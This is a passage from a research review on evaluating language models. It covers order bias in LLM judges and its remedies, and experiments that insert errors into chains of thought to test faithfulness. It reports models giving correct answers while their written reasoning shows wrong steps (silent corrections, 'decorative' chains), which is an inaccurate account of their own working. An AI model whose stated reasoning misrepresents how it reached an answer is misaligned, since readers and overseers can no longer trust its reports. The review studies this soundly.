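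An experimenter can sometimes estimate the order term *b* without having every pair judged in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three log-odds are *s*_A − *s*_B + *b*, *s*_B − *s*_C + *b* and *s*_C − *s*_A + *b*. The scores cancel in the sum, which is 3*b*, so *b* can be estimated from enough comparisons in these orders alone.

The method produces scores for systems, which suits a leaderboard but doesn't show which of two particular answers is better. Cai and colleagues also discard ties and assume that each judge's order term is the same for every pair. In simulations that broke this assumption, the method's agreement with the true ranking fell from about 0.97 to 0.93 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. Since a judge's bias can differ greatly between tasks, a term estimated on one task may not suit another.

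### What human comparisons add in DIAL

People may disagree with the judges' ranking even after order effects are removed. DIAL uses a limited set of human comparisons to address this. It first estimates each judge's scores and order term, then extracts the pattern of scores that the judges share. In its simpler form, it assumes that human scores are a multiple of this shared pattern and estimates the multiple from the human comparisons. With 20 candidates, this means estimating one number instead of 19 from the human data.

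This saves a lot of human work if the assumption holds. In a simulation where people shared the judges' consensus exactly, DIAL reached a τ of 0.98 with 200 or fewer human comparisons, while human comparisons alone reached 0.75. But in this form, the human comparisons only set a positive number that multiplies all the judges' scores, which changes how far apart the candidates are but not their ranking.

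The adaptive form lets human comparisons change the consensus itself. It sets the weight given to the judges by estimating how well each possible setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. Cai and colleagues tested both forms on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chat answers, a model fitted only to human comparisons needed 800 of them to give finite scores in every trial. Both forms of DIAL agreed well with the ranking from held-out human votes at smaller sample sizes. When judge verdicts were scarce, adding human comparisons improved the adaptive form but barely improved the simpler one.

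The consensus also failed for non-English prompts. With all the available human comparisons for these prompts, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus in every trial where it could be computed. Refitting the consensus on non-English prompts removed the mismatch. A developer who checks only the pooled results could miss such a problem.

### Training a judge on both orders

Another approach changes the judge itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to reason before judging. They built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they knew, or could assume, which answer was better. For ordinary requests, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the request. For mathematics, the worse answer reached the wrong result.

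The pairwise judge is trained on both orders of each pair in the same batch. Its basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict. A stricter version gives 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, so a judge that always picks the answer shown first gets no reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded when the better answer gets the higher score. Its verdict can't flip when the answers are reordered, but it can give both the same score. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

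| J1 judge | Right (in both orders, if pairwise) | Flip or tie | Wrong (in both orders, if pairwise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, basic reward | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| 8B pairwise, stricter reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |
| 70B pairwise, basic reward | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% |

The paper contrasts inconsistencies of "up to 20%" in its best pairwise judge, a 70B model, with ties as low as 9% in the 8B pointwise judge. At equal size, the pointwise judge still leaves fewer pairs undecided, but it is also wrong more often. Its advantage is mostly that it decides more pairs. If a coin toss settled every inconsistency and tie, the two 70B judges would both be right about 72% of the time, and the 8B pointwise judge would match the 8B pairwise judge with the stricter reward at about 58%.

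The stricter reward had a similar effect. It cut the 8B judge's flips by 8.1 percentage points, with 4.8 points changing to verdicts that were correct in both orders and 3.3 to verdicts that were wrong in both.

A user who runs a pairwise judge only once gets a definite verdict and cannot tell whether it would flip if the answers were in the other order. A tie between two scores is visible immediately, and the user can ask for another opinion or average several scores for each answer, which reduced ties in J1. A tie may only mean that the scale is too coarse, whereas a flip means that something other than the answers' content changed the verdict.

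Later work has adopted similar training. *MJ1* (2026) extends the both-orders reward to judges of images and text, which doubles each group of training outputs from 32 to 64. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports a gain of 5.3 points on a both-orders consistency score, compared with 1.4 from ordinary fine-tuning. But training a model to judge doesn't by itself make it stable. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the accuracy of RRM-7B, an existing trained judge, differed by 46.2 points between answer orders on a test of instruction following. The paper's own judge, which was trained with answers in random order, stayed stable.

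### Making the model blind to order

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that guarantees the same output in both orders without training. PINE changes attention, the operation through which a model combines information from different parts of its prompt.

Order normally enters attention in two ways. Each token (a word or part of a word) can draw only on earlier tokens, so the second answer's representation can include information from the first but not the reverse. The model also encodes positions, which makes the weight on a token depend on its distance. PINE changes both:

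1. It lets the two answers draw on each other, while the words within each answer keep their normal order.
2. When the model processes a token in one answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one in the prompt. Each answer therefore sees the other as coming before it.
3. For text after both answers, including the verdict, PINE measures how strongly the current token attends to each answer when positions are ignored. It assigns the nearer position to the answer with more attention per token.

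None of these steps uses the original order of the answers. If PINE applies them in every layer of the model, the output can't depend on that order either.

The table gives percent accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench. The better answer is always first in the first column of results, always second in the second column, and randomly placed in the third.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
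|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

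PINE is more accurate than random ordering for every model, by 0.8 to 11.7 points and by 7.1 on average. These gains may be overstated, because accuracy in random order should fall near the average of the two fixed orders, but for four of the nine models it is lower than both. PINE's mean gain over that average is 3.6 points, with almost no gain for Llama 3 8B and a loss of nearly 7 points for Qwen 1.5 72B. On all of RewardBench, PINE changes accuracy by −1.1 to +5.1 points relative to random order.

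Judging with PINE takes about twice as long as normal, roughly as long as running the judge in both orders. It also requires control over the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial service don't have. The tests cover models released in 2024 or earlier, none of them trained to reason at length. Because PINE gives the same verdict in either order, users can no longer treat a flipped verdict as a warning that the judge can't tell which answer is better.

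### Errors that survive a swap

All four remedies can leave a judge with a stable but wrong verdict. Even with PINE, Llama 3 70B chose the worse answer on about one in eight RewardBench reasoning pairs. In the order-folding study, a second judge agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 86.1% of the order-stable comparisons.

Some of these errors come from other biases. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one padded with authoritative-sounding elaboration. The model chose the padded answer every time. Such a preference would look like a stable verdict when each pair is judged in both orders.

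A Bradley–Terry model can't remove a judge's bias towards elaborated answers the way it removes an order effect. An experimenter can swap the order of two answers, but an elaborated answer is elaborated in every comparison. If *c* is the size of the bias, only the sum of an elaborated answer's quality and *c* can be estimated from the verdicts. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged, so more comparisons can't separate the two. Any estimate of *c* therefore rests on an assumption, for instance that elaborated answers are no better on average than others. Correcting for *c* can also make the results worse when the judge is unbiased. In a simulation with such a judge, the correction reduced the share of the five best answers that the method found from 86% to 79%.

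The researchers propose two solutions. The first is to write a plain and an elaborated version of the same content, which varies elaboration while keeping quality fixed, just as swapping answers varies their order. The second is to use a few answers with trusted labels to check whether the correction brings the judge's verdicts closer to those labels.

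## Experiments that insert an error into the reasoning

A swap test changes the order of two answers but not their wording, so a change of verdict must come from the order or from chance. Researchers test a model's written reasoning in a similar way. They take a chain of steps that leads to the right answer, put a mistake into one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. They then record whether the final answer is right and, in some studies, whether the continuation mentions the mistake.

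In the triangle example, an experimenter might change the hypotenuse from 13 to 16. An answer of 33 would mean that the model carried the error forward. An answer of 30 would mean that it corrected the error, either openly, by retracting the 16 in the text, or silently. The experimenter knows where the error is and which value it replaced, so nobody has to search the chain for mistakes.

### The added-mistake test

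Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had an assistant model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. A second model rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. The researchers measured how often it chose the same option as it had after the original chain.

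They plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the position of the mistake and measured the area above the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. It was 0.52 for algebra problems, 0.31 for logic questions from a civil service exam and 0.07 for easy science questions. The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without a chain of reasoning, so it had little need for one.

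A changed answer is good evidence that the chain influenced the answer. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain, pointed out the mistake and fixed it, or fixed it silently. Lanham and colleagues compared only the answers, so their results don't distinguish these cases. They also estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so in some cases the edit may have failed and left nothing to fix.

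Multiple-choice options can also hide the effect of an inserted error. One question asks for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The altered chain uses 20% instead of 24% and arrives at 6%, which is not among the options, and the model picks 4.67%. The option nearest to 6% was the correct answer, 7.2%. If the model had picked it, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the error to the last step.

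### Sorting the recoveries by hand

Yee and colleagues avoided both difficulties by using word problems with numerical answers and having people read every response. The word problems came from four collections of school arithmetic (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K), and the models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. For each model and collection, the researchers sampled 300 valid chains with correct answers and altered a number in each. The model continued each altered chain at temperature 0, and a second prompt then asked for the answer alone.

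Three students divided the responses among themselves and met weekly to review their labels. They sorted the correct answers into five groups. Three groups counted as faithful recoveries, in which the text names the error, redoes the calculation, or gives the correct value straight after the wrong one. The other two counted as unfaithful, in which the correct value appears with no visible source or the text after the error makes no sense. The researchers had also tried to have a language model do the sorting but couldn't make it accurate enough, so later studies that rely on one may mislabel some responses.

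The published tables don't show how many responses in the faithful group named the error in words, so the faithful rates are an upper limit on open correction and the unfaithful rates are a lower limit on silent correction.

The first experiment compared small errors, which added 1 to the correct value, with large ones, which added 101. The table combines the four collections and gives percentages of all responses.

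| Model | Error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 55.6 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 87.5 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 35.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 2.0 | 87.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 4.4 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 16.2 | 72.7 | 11.0 |

All three models recovered more often from the large errors, but the differences between models are more striking. On the same kinds of problems and errors, GPT-4 usually showed some basis for the right value in its written reasoning, while Claude 3 Opus almost never did.

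In the second experiment, the altered numbers were off by at most 3. In one condition, the researchers also replaced ten random characters in the text before the error, leaving the numbers unchanged, to make the reasoning look careless. In another, they did not replace any characters but asked the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes.

| Model | Condition | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
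|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Error only | 56.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4 | Typing noise | 71.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 | Request to fix mistakes | 63.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Error only | 3.1 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Typing noise | 0.7 | 98.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Request to fix mistakes | 14.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Error only | 4.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Typing noise | 3.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Request to fix mistakes | 8.3 | 49.9 |

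Ten wrong characters were enough to make Claude 3 Opus recover from 99% of the errors, almost always with no sign of the correction in the text. Asking the models to fix mistakes had a smaller effect on how often they recovered, but it made Claude's recoveries visible nearly five times as often.

The third experiment, on GPT-4 only, varied how much the text revealed about the correct value. A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or the chain. In one example, each acre of a farm produces 5 tons of grapes. The altered chain says 7, but GPT-4 then multiplies the 10 acres by 5 and gets the right answer. A calculation error changes a number where it first appears, so the model can't look up the correct value. A propagated error changes a calculated number in two places, which makes the wrong value look confirmed.

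GPT-4 recovered from 97% of copying errors, 77% of calculation errors and 41% of propagated errors. Across these three error types, faithful recoveries fell from 66% to 57% to 18%, while unfaithful recoveries went from 31% to 20% to 23%. The change from calculation to propagated errors varied by dataset, with unfaithful recoveries rising from 21% to 41% on SVAMP and falling from 27% to 14% on GSM8K.

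Counting only correct answers also misses some silent corrections. In one of the propagated examples, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered chain puts Samantha at $123. GPT-4 uses that figure to calculate Daisy's amount as $173, but then uses the correct $125 for Samantha when it adds up the total, and gets $398 instead of $400. The experiment records only a wrong answer, even though GPT-4 silently corrected one of the two wrong amounts.

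### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms. They borrow the argument from neuropsychology, where researchers infer that two behaviours come from separate processes when they respond differently to the same intervention. In their summary, whatever raised the rate of one kind of recovery lowered the rate of the other.

That summary fits GPT-4's results for large errors and typing noise, but not Llama 3's results for large errors, where faithful recoveries rose from 4% to 16% and unfaithful ones from 44% to 73%. For Claude 3 Opus, large errors raised unfaithful recoveries by 26 points, while faithful ones fell from 30 cases to 20, which could be chance. The researchers' statistical test still finds a significant difference for all three models, but it checks only whether the mix of faithful and unfaithful recoveries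 changed.

A single mechanism could also change the mix of silent and visible corrections. Suppose a model has one internal signal that something is wrong. A weak signal leads it to use the right value, and a strong one leads it to show the correction as well. Larger errors would then give stronger signals, turning some silent corrections into visible ones and some missed errors into silent corrections, so the rate of silent correction could rise or fall. It would tend to fall for GPT-4, which already recovered from most small errors, and rise for Llama 3, which missed half of them.

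This explanation does not easily account for Claude 3 Opus's results with typing noise. The model's total recoveries rose from 68% to 99%, but its faithful recoveries fell from 30 of 975 responses to 7 of 974. Under this explanation, the stronger signal should have made repairs more visible. Something else must affect whether the model shows its repair. That might be a second mechanism, or only a matter of style, if a model continuing careless text is less likely to stop and comment on it.

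The evidence supports the conclusion that how often a model corrects errors and how often it shows the correction can change separately, and that the relation between them differs from model to model. This is a weaker conclusion than that there are two mechanisms. The statistical result also depends somewhat on definitions, since the difference for GPT-4 in the second experiment was no longer significant when the researchers left out responses with incoherent text.

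### Errors at the start of a reasoning model's chain

The models in that study wrote short chains of reasoning when prompted. Phan and colleagues ran the test on reasoning models, using Qwen3-4B and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had derived from its larger R1 model.

For each question in GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems, GPT-5 wrote a few natural-sounding opening steps, made an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible point, and stopped there without hinting at the mistake. The researchers placed this text directly after the marker that opens the tested model's thinking, so every model began its reasoning on a given question with the same mistake, written by another model. The altered sets are called GSM8K-Error and MATH500-Error.

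The R1 models gave a correct answer below a chain with a wrong conclusion in 55–78% of GSM8K-Error cases and 41–59% of MATH500-Error cases. Their chains reached the correct conclusion in fewer than 6% of GSM8K-Error cases. Qwen3-4B behaved differently. Its chain recovered in 42.7% of GSM8K-Error cases and 81.9% of MATH500-Error cases, and only the final answer recovered in another 20.1% and 10.8%. (An appendix to the paper gives 5.8% for the last figure.)

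Phan and colleagues call the recoveries inside the chain explicit corrections, but they sorted responses by whether the chain's conclusion was right and did not check whether the text named the error. A chain that replaced the wrong number without mentioning the error and then reached the correct conclusion would count as explicit. The figures for Qwen3-4B are therefore upper limits on how often the model openly corrected the error, much like the faithful rates in the earlier study.

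The two studies also classify some corrections differently. In the worked example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The chain starts from 3 + 4 = 6 and concludes that she earns $20. The final answer then reworks the whole problem, with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18. The students who labelled responses for Yee and colleagues would probably have called this faithful because it redoes the calculation. Under the replay test it is silent because nothing retracts the 6 or the $20. Someone who read the chain to learn how the model reached $18 would be misled, although the final answer shows valid working.

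A small cue could lead the model to correct the error in the chain itself, as the request to fix mistakes had done for Claude 3 Opus. Adding the word "Wait" lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of correct answers after wrong chains from 74% to 30% on GSM8K-Error. The researchers attribute this drop to the model fixing more errors in its chain. On MATH500-Error, the same word raised the rate slightly.

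### Did the models solve the problem again?

Both sets of problems are public, so the models might have remembered the answers from training. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. The R1 models still gave correct answers despite wrong reasoning chains in 69–72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20% to 49%. Remembered answers would have been wrong for the new numbers, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

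The model might also ignore the chain and solve the problem from scratch when it writes the answer. Phan and colleagues tried three changes that bear on this possibility: ending the chain directly after the inserted error, hiding the question so that the model had only the wrong chain to work from, and making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table gives the percentage of GSM8K-Error cases in which the chain was wrong but the answer was correct.

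| Model | Full wrong chain | Chain ends after the error | Question hidden | Answer refers to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1 8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1 14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1 32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

The researchers conclude from the last two columns that the models were not simply ignoring the chain. That is true in one sense, because with the question hidden, the numbers in the answer had to come from the chain. But in the printed example, the chain still contains the 3 eggs, the 4 eggs, the 16 and the price of $2, which are all the numbers needed to solve the problem. The model adds 3 and 4 again and works forward from there, so it took its numbers from the chain but disregarded the chain's results.

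The opening phrase doesn't guarantee that a model's answer follows the chain either. In the example, the model writes "Based on my thinking above" but then redoes the calculation from the beginning, with 7 in place of 6. The phrase did lower the rate for every model, so it may have made some answers follow the chain.

The second column shows the strongest sign of fresh solving. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference whether the chain stopped at the error or continued to a wrong conclusion. On MATH500-Error, the two rates differed by less than one point for all three R1 models (41.0% and 41.6%, 58.2% and 58.0%, and 53.8% in both cases). We would expect this if the models solved the problem in the answer regardless of what the chain concluded. The jump for Qwen3-4B probably has a different cause. A chain that stops at the error cannot correct it, so any recovery has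 to happen in the answer.

The controls thus make memory an unlikely explanation, but much of the effect could still come from the models solving the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues favour a hidden ability to detect errors, and much of their evidence comes from measurements of the models' internal activations. Under either explanation, the chain doesn't show the reader the calculation behind the answer.

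### Results that models adopt

Models can also accept a wrong number that they are able to correct. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in the results, leaving the working intact. They put each altered chain in a reasoning model's prompt as its "previous thought" and asked the same question again. They counted only problems that the model could solve unaided.

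If *D* is the number of altered digits and *C* the number of them that the model repeats in its answer, their measure of adoption is

*D* / (2*D* − *C*).

The score is 0.5 when the model repeats none of the altered digits and 1 when it repeats them all. On word problems with a single altered digit, the average score was 1 for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, 0.67 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5 for o3-mini. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still scored 1 when told in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong and that they should ignore it. However, the test had only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 returned no answer on three of them.

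In one of the arithmetic examples, the steps are right but the answer is wrong, the reverse of a silent correction. The task was to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The researchers altered one digit of the correct result, 159,973,388,714,262, turning the 388 into 389. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied the numbers again and got every partial sum right up to the last step, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. It then wrote the altered total instead of the correct sum. As in the triangle example, where the steps are wrong and the answer is right, the answer came from somewhere other than the written steps.

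These results seem to conflict with those of Phan and colleagues, whose R1 models overrode a wrong conclusion in most GSM8K-Error cases. Harder arithmetic may explain the difference. A model can add 3 and 4 in a single step, while an eight-digit multiplication takes many steps, each of which can go wrong, and the word problems in Cui and colleagues' test also contained very large numbers. The models often appeared to check the supplied result only briefly before accepting it, and their reasoning time fell, in some cases by more than 60%. They resisted better when more digits were altered, which agrees with the finding that models recover more easily from an error of 101 than from an error of 1.

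### Whose text the model continues

In those tests, most models were reading a chain they hadn't written. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point, swapping an operation or changing a key phrase, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. In a second condition, all seven models continued the same set of altered openings, all written by another model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

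| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The authors stress that even models without special reasoning training can correct themselves partway through a response. The table supports this for the two models with about 70 billion parameters, but the three smallest models failed on more than four-fifths of the altered problems. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to its normal accuracy.

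The result for QwQ, a reasoning model, is the most direct evidence on how far to trust insertion tests. QwQ solved 66% of the problems after an error in its own opening but only 24% when the opening came from another model. Silver and colleagues found that whether QwQ checked its work as usual depended on the style of the preceding text. All the inserted errors in Phan and colleagues' study were in GPT-5's style, so GPT-5's brisk openings may partly explain why corrections were rare inside the R1 chains. The full DeepSeek-R1 did not show this weakness, but the smaller models derived from it might.

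Silver and colleagues saw both open and silent corrections but didn't count them separately. In one open correction, the altered text puts a worker's overtime pay at 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 first uses that figure, then writes that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculates.

### Asking newer models about the error

Saffarini (2026), in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems with four kinds of alteration: an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step. According to another Saffarini paper on the same trials, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, the alterations were made to each model's own chain of thought. After reading the altered chain, the model had to give one answer that followed it and another worked out from scratch.

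In the older tests, an unchanged answer after an alteration is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to take in the altered step. This design checks for that by also asking the model for an answer that follows the altered reasoning. In about a fifth of the trials, the model could follow the altered chain when asked, but its ordinary answer stayed the same. Saffarini calls such chains decorative.

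Saffarini scored 56.1% of the 1,320 trials as faithful, meaning that the written steps drove the answer. The rate was 67–69% for the newest leading models, 50–59% for older ones and 35–42% for the smallest. Lanham and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. They compared answers given with and without written steps, and on seven of eight tasks a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. But the two measures differ. To follow faulty steps deliberately, a model must carry out an unusual instruction exactly, and newer models may be better at that.

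Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered chain contained an error. They detected it in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. Models that had detected an error should often be able to report it, so these low rates are some evidence against hidden detection as the explanation for silent corrections. They are weak evidence about what the models can recognise, however, because the rate depends heavily on layout. It rose above 95% when the chain had numbered, templated steps, apparently because the models could then find the error by matching text. The low rates are also hard to reconcile with Phan and colleagues' tests on ProcessBench, where a model has to locate the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 79% accuracy in those tests.

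### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Inserting an error into a chain tests whether the chain affects the answer, which reading the chain cannot establish. If changing one number changes the answer, beyond the variation expected across repeated runs, the chain influenced the answer. If the answer stays right when the altered number should have made it wrong, the written steps don't account for it. Neither result shows how the model uses a chain that contains no mistake. A model might rely completely on its chain when each step matches what it can compute independently, and depart from it only when a step doesn't. Inserting an error would make it seem that such a model's answers never depend on its chain.

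Recovery rates from these experiments may also overstate how often a model recovers from its own mistakes. Yee and colleagues inserted errors only into chains that the model had got right, so it had already produced the correct value. A model's own errors probably fall more often on steps that are hard for it, where it may be unable to produce the correct value.

An inserted number is usually one that the model was unlikely to write, whereas the model's own errors were probable enough for it to produce them. After 5² + 12² = 169, a capable model gives very little probability to a hypotenuse of 16, and the oddity of the number may prompt a correction. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may have been artificially easy to correct for this reason. They suggest inserting wrong continuations to which the model assigns a high probability, which would require access to those probabilities.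 Unfamiliar style can make correction less likely, as QwQ's results show, so the measured correction rates could be too high for one model and too low for another.

Arithmetic slips are also atypical of the mistakes that models make. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty chains of reasoning that GPT-4 had produced on its own. Only seven contained the kind of error their experiments imitated, a calculation error that was carried forward. Six more skipped steps in a way that resembled an unfaithful recovery. When Phan and colleagues ran their four models without inserted errors, a correct answer followed a wrong chain in at most 1.9% of responses.

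## Silent corrections in unedited reasoning

Inserting an error shows how a model handles a mistake that an experimenter chose. To find out how often models silently correct their own mistakes, researchers have to search unedited reasoning chains without knowing whether or where they contain errors.

### Restoration errors in GPT-3 and GPT-4

Dziri and colleagues, who defined the restoration error in 2023, studied three tasks that known algorithms can solve: long multiplication, logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and a GPT-3 model trained on worked solutions wrote out their intermediate results. The researchers could therefore look for restoration errors by comparing each result with the algorithm's.

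Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list problem. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, since the models had reached correct values through incorrect computations. Some of the restoration errors in the list problem may also have been due to chance. Some of its results, such as whether to take a number, have only two possible values, so an incorrect computation will often give the correct one.

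Restoration errors made up almost none of the multiplication results. Yet 82.3% of the correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit problems, a size absent from the training examples, followed at least one error in the working. Correct answers were probably rare, because the trained GPT-3 failed on problems larger than those it had trained on, and this would reconcile the two figures. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data contained many multiplication problems with answers but few with intermediate steps.

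### Five models on three benchmarks

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections in ordinary written solutions by newer models. Five models without extended thinking answered 8,792 problems from GSM8K, 12,500 harder high-school problems from MATH, and 1,761 mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each model answered every problem once, in numbered steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the responses in four passes:

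1. It checked the final answer, and only correct responses stayed in the study.
2. It marked each step as correct or incorrect.
3. It read all the steps together and sorted the faulty ones. A step was "unused" if the answer did not depend on it, "incorrect" if later steps clearly used its wrong result, and "unfaithful" if a later step or the answer silently corrected it.
4. It re-examined each "unfaithful" step separately.

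The table gives the number of responses still flagged after the last pass, and their share of each model's correct responses.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 (0.00%) | 6 (0.08%) | 1 (0.01%) | 9 (0.12%) | 3 (0.04%) |
| MATH | 48 (0.44%) | 110 (1.14%) | 178 (1.85%) | 195 (2.07%) | 207 (1.97%) |
| MMLU | 3 (0.22%) | 9 (0.70%) | 15 (1.12%) | 28 (2.14%) | 13 (0.94%) |

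Of the 825 flagged responses, 738 were solutions to MATH problems. Over all five models, the share of responses flagged was roughly thirty times higher on MATH than on GSM8K.

### What the grader flagged

In one flagged GSM8K solution, Bernadette wants to reach a film premiere 5 minutes before Wayne. His drive takes 4 minutes and hers takes 16. The question is how much earlier than Wayne she should leave. She must leave 16 + 5 = 21 minutes before he arrives, and he leaves 4 minutes before he arrives, so the answer is 17 minutes.

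In step 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds the 5-minute gap to Wayne's 4-minute drive and concludes that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before he arrives. In step 5, it gets 9 again, but then mentions her 16-minute drive and concludes that she must leave 21 minutes before he arrives. In step 6, it subtracts Wayne's 4-minute drive and concludes that she must leave 17 minutes before he does. Someone who kept the 9 would get 5 minutes instead. The model never retracts the 9 in the text, so the correction is silent under the replay test.

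Step 5 mentions both the 5 and the 16, so a reader can still work out where the 21 came from, although the sum appears only in the grader's comment and not in the solution. Under Yee and colleagues' looser definition, this might therefore count as a faithful recovery.

The banana problem, in which GPT-4o wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, is less clear. Taken literally, the equation makes *y* zero and the number of bananas on the tree 170 instead of 310, but it may be only a notation error.

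Arcuschin and colleagues print three more GSM8K examples, and in each the grader seems to have made a mistake:

- DeepSeek V3 calculates the price of a banana as −60, writes that a price can't be negative, and continues with 60. This is an open correction. The grader also objects that a banana at 60 would require an orange at 150, overlooking that the difference between a pear at 90 and an orange at 30 is already 60. (The published counts list no flagged GSM8K response for DeepSeek V3, so the example may come from another run.)
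- Llama 3.3 writes that a javelin thrower must stand at least one foot beyond a dragon's flames. The grader notes that no later step uses this claim. By the study's own definitions, that makes the step unused.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro adds one rescued plant back to a garden. The grader argues for two and writes that the mistake affects the final answer. But the final answer was right, and an error that carries through to the answer has not been corrected.

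These five examples are not a random sample, so they can't be used to adjust the counts, but they do show how easily false alarms could account for rates this low. A grader that wrongly flags one step in 300 will flag about 2% of sound six-step solutions. In a separate search for illogical shortcuts, a newer Claude model flagged 73 of 2,817 steps, or about one in 39, in real solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Arcuschin and colleagues reviewed the flagged responses in that search by hand.

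The grader can also miss silent corrections. The last pass examines only steps that the third pass flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound because nobody can be sure of finding every error in a chain. But the counts also include false alarms, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### Memorised answers

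Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of restoration errors except in cases of likely contamination, where the benchmark problems were probably in the models' training data. If a model has memorised that the answer to the premiere problem is 17, it can write a faulty step and then continue with steps that lead to 17. This looks like a correction even though the model has not noticed that 9 is wrong.

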